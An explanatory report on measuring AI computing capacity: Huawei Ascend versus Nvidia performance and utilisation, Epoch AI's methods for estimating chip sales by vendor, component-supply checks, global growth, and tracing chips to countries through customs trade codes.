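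A system that needs more chips for the same work also has more parts that can fail. Tao points out that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, and blames the conventional way of linking servers. But the number of chips also matters, since at the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would stop about once an hour. Large supernodes also need more switches and optical modules, which can fail too.

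Huawei says customers have nevertheless deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910C chips (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 chips, although the one shown in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024. A planned successor has 15,488 chips. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) also gives this figure.

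These chip counts are hard to compare with Nvidia's 72. In Nvidia's rack, as in the CloudMatrix 384, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this across 8,192 chips, so distant chips share links that may become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can put data into the network, but not how much data one half of the machine can send to the other. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot tell how well the system would run one large job.

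### Utilisation in training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated operations that a real job achieves. For training, engineers usually estimate it as follows:

utilisation = (6 × weights used per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × rated speed)

The 6 stands for two operations per weight to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Three recent reports give measured values:

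| Chips | Job | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 Ascends | Training Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion weights) | 30.0%, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips |
| Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system | Further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion weights) | 34.2%, up from 11.7% |
| Nvidia B300s | Training the Beam model | 21% in steady running, 18% including slow restarts |

The reported figures show the Ascend clusters reaching a higher share of their rated speed. However, the B300 figures come from a single project, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which cannot represent all Nvidia clusters. Faster chips are also harder to use fully. At 21% of its rated speed, a B300 still does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with roughly 270 trillion for a 910C at 34%.

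The reports may also count different work. Pangu Ultra MoE uses 39 billion weights per token and trained at 1.46 million tokens per second. If it trained on 910Bs, the chip that the Pangu team simulated, the formula above gives a utilisation of about 18%, not the reported 30%. The team probably included calculations that the formula omits, such as attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. The Beam developers left attention out, though it made up only about 2% of their model's operations. The ratio between two published utilisations may therefore reflect different counting methods.

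Comparisons on the same hardware are safer, and they show how much software matters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that communication took up 52% of the chips' recorded working time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the model's attention steps kept the calculating circuits only about 10% busy, because the chips were mostly moving data. The same chips did nearly three times as much useful work after the institute's engineers changed how they divided the work, overlapped more communication with calculation and rewrote the slowest routines.

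Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, cut the time per training step by 30% on 8 Ascend chips and by 25% on 64, compared with two standard training programs. That is equivalent to having 42% and 34% more chips, respectively.

Stoppages reduce the total further. Cunningham estimates that LongCat-2.0 required about 10²⁵ operations and that Meituan probably used chips similar to the 910B. At 320 trillion FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, 50,000 of them would finish in 24 days without stoppages. He assumes that they made progress only 40 to 75% of the time, so the run would have taken 32 to 60 days. Meituan has not published the actual duration.

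### Measured speed in inference

The most detailed inference figures for Ascend come from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, in 8-bit format. They used 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips, including the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

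| Chips and source of the figures | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, test with the SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both phases, more than expected from its rating of 0.81 H100e. The decode result is close to the 94% expected from memory bandwidth. However, Huawei tuned its own system with the AI company SiliconFlow and took the Nvidia results from other people's tests under slightly different conditions, such as the H100 serving 128 requests at a time and the 910C 96. Speed also depends on how long users are willing to wait. When Huawei cut the time per token from about 50 milliseconds to 15, decode speed fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

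An ordinary customer may get much less. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes running two DeepSeek-based models on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. He had to make twelve changes to Huawei's software before the models ran correctly, and he had to turn off several features meant to speed them up. One service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time, and its total output fell with six or more. Chips crashed under sustained load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Yu warns that he tested only one server, took rough measurements and chose models that are especially hard to run.

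Huawei's software, CANN, is newer than Nvidia's CUDA and has fewer users to find its faults. Programs written for CUDA do not run directly on Ascend chips, and *MindVL* (2025) notes that simple conversions are costly and lose performance. Training suffers most because one fault can halt thousands of chips, while an inference service can restart one copy of a model and keep the others running. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run. Meituan's later success with LongCat-2.0 suggests that such problems can be solved.

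Software makes a large difference on Nvidia's chips as well. SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack with one program and 9,228 with another. AMD's MI300X is rated 32% faster than the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic and has about 60% more bandwidth, but *AI Application Benchmarking* found it 17% slower in inference at 700 watts. Vendors' own tests deserve particular caution. The Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 beats the H200, but DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) points out that this claim covers only selected metrics.

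### Applying a discount

To convert a rated total into an effective one, an analyst can multiply it by relative utilisation:

effective H100e = rated H100e × (utilisation of the chip ÷ utilisation of an Nvidia chip on the same job)

The table applies this to the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, with Nvidia's output fixed at 23 million.

| Ascend utilisation relative to Nvidia's | Effective H100e | Nvidia's lead |
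|---|---|---|
| 100% | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| 90% | 792,000 | 29 to 1 |
| 75% | 660,000 | 35 to 1 |
| 60% | 528,000 | 44 to 1 |

The effect on a country's total is smaller if it also has Nvidia chips. If Ascend chips make up 40% of a stock of 1 million H100e, a relative utilisation of 60% lowers the total to 840,000, and 90% lowers it to 960,000.

Comparing measured speed with rated speed gives a rough idea of which row to use. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C ran at about 60% of the speed of an H100, according to Blablová and Rahman. Dividing that by the chip's rating of 0.81 H100e gives a relative utilisation of 74%. Cunningham, using a model rather than tests, estimates that a GB300 has about five times the rated speed of a 950DT but delivers eight to ten times as much training, which implies a relative utilisation of 50 to 63% for the 950DT.

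By the same method, Huawei's chips do better in inference than their arithmetic ratings predict. Huawei's results for the 910C work out at about 110% of the predicted performance. In Cunningham's model, the GB300 generates only about three times as many tokens as the 950DT, which implies more than 150% for the 950DT. The reason is that the 950DT has more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the GB300, which an arithmetic rating doesn't measure, not that it has better software. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip. Cunningham considers this reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training.

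A discount of 10 to 40% therefore suits estimates of training capacity, though going by Cunningham's figures, even 40% may be too small. For inference, weighting chips by bandwidth is a better starting point. Adding a discount or bonus derived from arithmetic ratings would then count the effect of bandwidth twice.

Small discounts to a chip's rated speed are hard to justify because performance can vary even between servers with the same chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) found differences of up to 14% between two B200 servers running image-recognition models. The B300, which has the same 16-bit rating as the B200, was slower on some of these models and faster on another.

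Most published totals use rated speed without discounting it for real performance. Epoch AI describes H100e as an on-paper measure and thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its total suggests. A single correction would require knowing how much of each country's capacity goes to training and how much to inference, which companies rarely disclose. It would also go out of date quickly, because engineers can get more output from the same chips. One team nearly tripled the output of its Ascend chips this way. Rated speeds stay fixed and anyone can check them, so analysts usually publish the rated total and leave readers to adjust it.

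## Estimating how many chips vendors have sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sells. Analysts can estimate that number by dividing revenue by the price of a chip, but the revenue comes from several chip models and some non-chip sales, and Nvidia does not publish its prices. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how its researchers deal with these problems and adapt the method for companies that disclose less.

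### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports what it earns from "compute" for data centres separately from networking equipment. This compute revenue was $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111 billion in the following nine months. Epoch AI converts it into chips in four steps:

1. Subtract software and cloud services, which make up 1 to 5% of compute revenue.
2. Split the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say when they present quarterly results.
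3. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated price, based on press reports and analysts' figures.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to find out how uncertain the result is.

The quarter from February to April 2025 can serve as an example. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, about 13% of its compute revenue, so the total was about $35 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud leaves $34 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, and the remainder came from H100s and H200s. Dividing by Epoch AI's price ranges gives these rough numbers:

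| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips at the middle price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 640,000 | 570,000–720,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 | 350,000–460,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 220,000 | 190,000–250,000 |

The H20s account for about a third of the chips but only 3% of the H100e.

Prices are the hardest input to estimate, because large customers negotiate discounts and many published prices are for whole servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s cost 38% more than the chips alone. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, which raises its revenue per chip, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

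The fourth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which Epoch AI also uses for Huawei's chips. One round might combine a price of $35,000 for a B200 with 68% for Blackwell's share and 2% for software. After many rounds, the middle answer becomes the estimate. Cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the answers leaves the 90% credence interval. This interval is narrower than the range between the two most extreme answers, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

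Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The interval covers only the uncertainty that the researchers put into the model. If the true chip price lies outside the range they chose, running more simulations will not correct the estimate.

### The Hopper generation

The H100 and H200 belong to a generation that Nvidia calls Hopper. In late 2025 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI's revenue split gives about $126 billion for the same chips, and its price estimates average about $30,000. The result depends on which revenue and which price an analyst uses:

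| Revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $126 billion (Epoch AI) | $30,000 (Epoch AI) | 4.2 million |
| $126 billion (Epoch AI) | $25,000 (Huang) | 5.0 million |
| $100 billion (Huang) | $25,000 (Huang) | 4.0 million |

Epoch AI's full model, which uses a different price for each year, gives 4.3 million, about 7% more than Huang's figure. The 5 million in the second row is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement, since a chief executive is unlikely to round 5 million down to 4 million.

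The two revenue figures differ by $26 billion. Server parts other than the chips could explain up to about $12 billion of this, if they made up nearly 10% of the revenue. Another $2 billion to $3 billion may have come from the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that Epoch AI leaves out of its split. Huang's rounding may account for the remaining $11 billion or so.

The close match on chip numbers is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the model already included some of the information used to check it. Reported H100 prices for late 2024 and 2025 were mostly in the low to mid $20,000s, but Epoch AI set its price ranges for those years somewhat higher, partly because of Huang's figures.

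### The Blackwell shortfall

Epoch AI's model gives a total of 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, including 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. This is about 15% below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

The error is larger than the model's uncertainty. Adding up the top of the 90% interval for every quarter and both chips gives 2.97 million, slightly below the disclosed number. All of the estimates would have to be near the top of their ranges at once to come close to that number, so at least one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong.

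Epoch AI suggests two main explanations. The first is that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At the model's prices, the missing 460,000 chips would have cost about $18 billion. That is roughly half of the model's Hopper revenue from October 2024, when its Blackwell sales begin, to October 2025. Such a large mistake seems unlikely, because Nvidia's managers were fairly specific about how revenue was split between the two.

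The second explanation is that Blackwell chips were cheaper than assumed. The model's roughly $100 billion in Blackwell revenue would cover 3 million chips if the average price were $33,000 instead of $39,000. Epoch AI prices every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but Nvidia also sells cheaper versions, including the B100. Lower prices combined with a smaller error in the revenue split could also explain the gap.

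Epoch AI did not resolve the difference. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the missing Blackwells would add more than 1 million H100e to the world total, or somewhat less if many were slower versions.

### Google's TPUs

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue from them to divide by price. It buys them from Broadcom, a US company that completes the design and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all advanced AI chips. Broadcom's revenue can therefore serve as a proxy for Google's spending.

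Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue, which includes networking chips and custom processors for other companies. In fiscal 2024, this revenue was $12.2 billion. Custom processors made up 65 to 70% of it, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates Google's 2025 spending at about $12 billion.

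Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The gross margin is the share of the price that remains after manufacturing costs. A TPU v7 costs around $5,000 to make, so Google pays $12,500 if Broadcom's margin is 60%, $10,000 if it is 50%, and about $14,300 if it is 65%. The same spending therefore buys 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at a 65% margin. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000. Two outside estimates are similar, at $12,000 and $13,000, but a third is $8,000.

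The mix of TPU models is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's estimates of it rely heavily on conversations with experts. A billion dollars buys about 240,000 of the older v6e chips or 83,000 v7s. Because a v7 is 2.5 times as fast as a v6e, the two purchases are much closer in total capacity, at about 226,000 H100e for the v6e and 194,000 for the v7. A wrong guess about the mix therefore affects the estimated number of chips far more than their estimated capacity.

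TPUs also provide far more rated computing per dollar than Nvidia's chips, as these typical prices from Epoch AI show:

| Chip | Price | H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (2024) | $28,000 | 1.00 | $28,000 |
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 system | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| AMD MI350X | $23,500 | 2.3 | $10,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

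Google's and Amazon's chip prices are what they pay their suppliers and exclude their own design work, while Nvidia's include its profit. A vendor's share of spending is therefore a poor guide to its share of computing. Misjudging Google's spending by $1 billion changes the estimated world total by about three times as much H100e as the same mistake for Nvidia.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has become harder to estimate. Six customers now account for most of Broadcom's custom-chip business, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. For Broadcom's quarter from February to April 2026, Epoch AI assumed that custom processors made up 60% of AI revenue and that Google accounted for 85% of custom-processor revenue.

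The same shares allow a rough check on a newer estimate. Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Based on those shares, Google would have spent $8.5 billion of that. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, so Google would have paid about $10,600 for each. That is within the $9,800 to $14,700 that Epoch AI considers plausible for a v7, though Broadcom's fiscal quarter and the quarter in Epoch AI's estimate may not cover quite the same months.

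### Amazon and AMD

Amazon does not report Trainium revenue in a form that analysts can divide by a chip price, so Epoch AI first based its estimate on large data centres. Using satellite images and company statements, it estimated that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites held 70 to 85% of the Trainium2s Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. Dividing by both shares gave a total of 1.3 million to 2.7 million chips.

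In January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted Amazon's number, which cut its estimate of the world total by about 700,000 H100e. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, but Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity adds an error of only about 10%.

The number of older Amazon chips is much less certain. Estimates for 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million, but even the high figure would add only about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because Amazon has given no volumes. Morgan Stanley forecast in early 2025 that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them that year.

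AMD reports a single revenue figure for data-centre products, which combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. It disclosed that Instinct revenue was more than $5 billion in 2024, including more than $1 billion in the second quarter. For most other quarters, Epoch AI has to estimate the Instinct share. In the second quarter of 2025, the estimated share was between 25% and 40% of $3.2 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. At $10,000 to $15,000 a chip, roughly the price range of AMD's main AI chips at the time, that is 54,000 to 130,000 chips. Epoch AI's model gives about 77,000.

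The split between AMD's models is also doubtful. Epoch AI's January 2026 data include 52,000 MI300As, a chip designed mainly for scientific computing, for the fourth quarter of 2024, although according to its methodology, sales of that chip fell after the third quarter.

The estimates for Amazon are the weakest of the four. Epoch AI has said it is least confident in them, although it may have written this before Amazon's announcement. The total Amazon disclosed is now more certain than any TPU or AMD figure, but it covers only one date. To estimate early 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Trainium2 would keep growing by about 17% a quarter, which gave 390,000 chips in the first quarter. It has no revenue figures to check whether that growth continued or how fast Trainium3 replaced the older chip.

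The ranges for AMD can be even wider in relative terms. The 90% interval for one AMD chip model in late 2025 runs from 8,000 to 36,000 units, but AMD supplies only about 5% of new capacity. Errors in the TPU estimates matter more than any except those for Nvidia, because Google is the second-largest source of new computing capacity.

### Checking sales against components

Each AI chip uses up scarce parts and factory time, so analysts can check whether suppliers could have supported the estimated sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD with three inputs:

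- Advanced wafers, the discs of silicon from which TSMC cuts the processor dies.
- CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins the processor and its memory on one base.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The check starts with estimated sales and adds chips that companies made but had not sold, such as the H20s left in stock when the US government blocked their export. It then moves demand back by eight to ten weeks, because manufacturers use the components before a chip is sold. The formula for packaging shows how Epoch AI converts chips into components:

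packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

It estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reports of factory capacity, and HBM from memory makers' revenue and market shares. In 2025 the four designers used these shares of world supply:

| Component | Share of supply used | Most that chip output could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 10% | tenfold |
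| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 15% |
| HBM (by value) | 90% | 11% |

The last column shows how much more the four designers could have produced if they had used the whole supply. Packaging and memory supply therefore rule out sales far above the estimates. Sales far below the estimates are also unlikely, because a lot of capacity would have sat idle while TSMC was describing its packaging as sold out. Wafer supply doesn't narrow the range further, because phones and other products use most of the wafers.

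The check doesn't resolve the Blackwell shortfall. The 460,000 missing chips would have needed about $1.6 billion of HBM, at about $15 per gigabyte. The four designers' estimated use left about $3.5 billion of the 2025 supply, which would have been enough for the missing chips even if other buyers took half of it.

Other analysts' figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and that AMD used 52,000 in 2025, compared with 55,000. The largest disagreement is over Google. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 70,000 wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated that TPUs used 51,000. Broadcom's other customers may explain part of the difference, but Google may also have bought more TPUs than Epoch AI estimates.

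The research firm TrendForce estimates that AMD accounted for 10% of the 2025 HBM market and Amazon for 8%, while Epoch AI estimates 7% and 6%. Epoch AI says it probably understates Amazon's use because it cannot see the memory stocks held by Amazon's suppliers.

This check is only partly independent. Demand for components is calculated from Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so the comparison tests only whether those estimates are possible. The outside analysts do not publish their methods and may rely on some of the same reports. Nvidia's accounts provide more convincing evidence. They record a $1.9 billion loss on unsold H20s, valued at manufacturing cost. Dividing that loss by Epoch AI's estimate of the manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that other reports gave. This supports the cost estimates, but not the selling prices behind Nvidia's sales figures.

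### World totals and growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date at more than 15 million H100e. It has since raised its estimate to about 20 million H100e for chips sold through the end of 2025, of which more than 10 million came from chips sold that year. Vendors had shipped about 20 million chips by then, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100, with slower TPUs, Trainiums and A100s offsetting the faster Blackwells.

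These totals leave out several smaller designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models much slower than an H100. Intel, Microsoft and start-ups such as Cerebras also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks chips from all the missing designers make up less than 10% of the world's capacity.

The next table compares the capacity sold in the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data and the 2025 figures from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit. The table omits Amazon's 2024 figure because the January data contain the Trainium estimate that Epoch AI later corrected.

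| Vendor | Late 2024 (H100e) | Late 2025 (H100e) | Growth | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,240,000 | 2,960,000 | 2.4-fold | 66% |
| Google | 283,000 | 976,000 | 3.4-fold | 22% |
| AMD | 205,000 | 226,000 | 1.1-fold | 5% |
| Amazon | – | 221,000 | – | 5% |
| Huawei | 45,000 | 132,000 | 2.9-fold | 3% |

Google's shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100e, after staying close to 1 million per quarter since late 2025. Over a full year, they grew about 2.5-fold, similar to the market as a whole.

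Across all vendors, the nine-month doubling time since 2024 equals growth of about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, covered the period since 2022. That period includes the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers.

Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so any slowdown could end once those sales appear.

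Vendors sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew by 26% a quarter, or 2.5-fold a year, vendors sold about 22 million more in the first three quarters of 2026, which would bring the world total to more than 40 million by the end of September. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. Applied to the roughly 15.5 million H100e sold by September 2025, that rate also gives about 40 million. Both totals are extrapolations of cumulative sales, not of the installed stock.

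The capacity to run AI agents grew faster than rated speed. Li estimates that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, using an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as rated speed.

### Why the total does not show where chips are

A vendor's sales figures show which chips it sold, but not where they ended up. Nvidia may sell a chip to a server maker, which sells the finished machine to a cloud company with data centres in several countries. Google's TPUs count as Broadcom's sales to a US company wherever Google installs them. The H20 is easier to locate than most chips because Nvidia designed it for China, but an H100 could be almost anywhere. The designer's nationality doesn't indicate where a chip is either, since Nvidia's chips are in data centres around the world.

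Dividing the world total between countries therefore requires other records. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

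## Tracing chips to countries through customs records

Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A chip that ends up in the United States, Malaysia or Germany has therefore crossed at least one border, usually on a circuit board or inside a server. Customs offices record the product code, value, origin and destination of each shipment. The published statistics don't name chip models, so analysts have to estimate the number of chips from the value of the goods.

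### What the product codes contain

Customs offices use the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes. The first six digits mean the same everywhere, and countries can add more digits of their own. AI hardware falls mainly under four codes:

| HS code | Category | AI hardware | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers |
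| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator boards | Graphics and sound cards for PCs |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Some accelerator boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators not yet on a board | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the first three codes. According to its notes, this sum can be too low, because some AI products fall under other codes, or too high, because the three codes also include ordinary computers. World imports under these codes already averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, before the boom in AI servers, and reached $50 billion in July 2025.

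Longer customs codes identify goods more precisely. Most GPUs fall under the ten-digit code 8473.30.1180, according to *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), but not every country publishes data at ten digits. International comparisons therefore use the six-digit code 8473.30, which also covers other computer parts.

The fourth code is a poor measure of AI capacity. World imports of processors and controllers fell by 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, although sales of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold that year. Counting chips instead of dollars doesn't help, because a B200 that costs more than $30,000 counts the same as any other chip. China exported $177 billion of chips of all kinds in the first half of 2026, but James (2026) points out in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* that the average one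 was worth about a dollar.

Chip codes also miss the chips inside finished machines. The United States reports $40 billion of chip imports, but *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that around $50 billion more arrived inside other goods. The estimate assumes that the US share of world chip use matches its share of the world economy, about a quarter.

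### From the value of servers to H100e

After deciding which imports are AI servers, an analyst can estimate the number of chips much as they would from a vendor's revenue. They divide the total value of the servers by the server cost per chip, which is the price of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it. The table shows how many AI chips $1 billion of imports could contain, using typical chip prices and assuming that every server costs 38% more than its chips, which is one estimate for H100 servers.

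| Chip in the servers | Server cost per chip | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $15,900 | 63,000 | 9,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | $38,600 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (GB200 system) | $51,100 | 19,600 | 49,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $16,600 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

The same import value can thus represent anything from 9,500 to 140,000 H100e, or none if the servers contain no AI chips. TPUs are the hardest case because there is no sale when Google ships its own servers to its own data centre abroad, so the declared value may depend on the company's accounting.

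Dates and export rules narrow the choice of row. In early 2025, for example, the H20 was the main data-centre chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China, so the first row is a better guide than the third to legal Chinese imports of Nvidia servers.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The small 2023 figure suggests that ordinary computers made up little of the 2025 total. If the March 2025 shipments were all H100 servers, Malaysia received about 48,000 H100e that month. If they were all B200 servers, it received about 92,000. The US government was then planning a quota of about 50,000 H100s in total for each country.

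### Transit, assembly and double counting

The Malaysian figure measures imports, including any goods that later left the country. A server or its parts may cross several borders before the server starts running, and each country on the way may record an import.

Suppose a company in Taiwan ships accelerator boards worth $100 million to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers worth $138 million and ships these to the United States. Mexico records $100 million of imports and the United States records $138 million. Their combined imports total $238 million, although the finished hardware is worth only $138 million.

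To remove the double count, analysts can estimate how many chips remain in each country:

chips that stay = chips made in the country + chips imported − chips exported

The analyst has to subtract exports from imports in chips rather than dollars. Measured in dollars, Mexico's imports minus its exports would be −$38 million because the factory added value, whereas the count in chips is correctly zero. But counting in chips requires two prices per chip, one for imported boards and one for exported servers, and an error in either makes the estimate for Mexico too high or too low.

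US import totals can also include the same chips twice if boards enter the United States, go to Mexico for assembly and return inside servers. Horwich (2026) reports in *Much more than microchips* that Mexico is both a major source of US imports of AI-related goods and a destination for growing US exports of them.

Customs offices also generally list a product's origin as the country where it last changed substantially, so the United States may record a server as Mexican even if its most valuable parts came from Taiwan. Even so, Taiwan overtook mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States in 2026, mainly because of AI hardware, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

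Trade through Hong Kong causes a different kind of double counting. UN trade data list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a chip that passes through the city on its way to Shenzhen counts as two imports. AEI notes that this inflates world totals. OEC ranks Hong Kong first for imports of processor chips in 2023, though the city mainly re-exports them.

Analysts can merge Hong Kong with the mainland and ignore trade between the two, but then they count chips that are still waiting at the border. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The merged figure for China would include about 600,000 H100e that nobody on the mainland could use yet.

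Goods in simple transit often don't enter a country's trade statistics, and false declarations put others under the wrong code. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in an airport's free trade zone, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The paperwork described them as electric components, so an analyst searching the server codes would not have found them. Their value comes to about $407,000 a server, or $51,000 a chip if each held eight, matching the table's figure for B200s above.

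### Comparing both sides of a trade flow

Most trade leaves two records, one from the exporting country and one from the importing country. Economists call these mirror data and compare them to find errors:

gap = imports recorded by the buyer's country − exports recorded by the seller's country

Many gaps between one country's export records and another's import records have ordinary causes. Import values often include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. Goods can leave in one month and arrive in the next, and an exporter may not know a shipment's final destination.

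The Federal Reserve data include both records for trade in computer hardware from Taiwan to the United States. Adding up the months gives these totals, in billions of dollars:

| HS code | 2024, US record | 2024, Taiwan's record | Jan–Jul 2025, US record | Jan–Jul 2025, Taiwan's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 6.7 | 31.8 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 25.0 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
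| All three | 47.6 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Taiwanese and US customs records for 2024 agreed almost perfectly on complete servers but disagreed on the other two codes. Taiwan recorded nearly five times as much as the US under "other computer units" and only about a quarter as much under "parts". The most likely reason is that the two customs offices put the same boards under different codes. An analyst who used only the parts code, 8473.30, would estimate this trade at $25 billion from US records and $7 billion from Taiwanese records.

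Adding the three codes removes most of the problem. Taiwan's total was 15% higher than the American one in 2024, and only 3% higher in early 2025. Monthly totals are much less reliable than annual ones. In February 2025, Taiwan recorded $7.3 billion of exports and the United States recorded $5.3 billion of imports, but in January the American figure was higher. Shipping times probably explain part of this.

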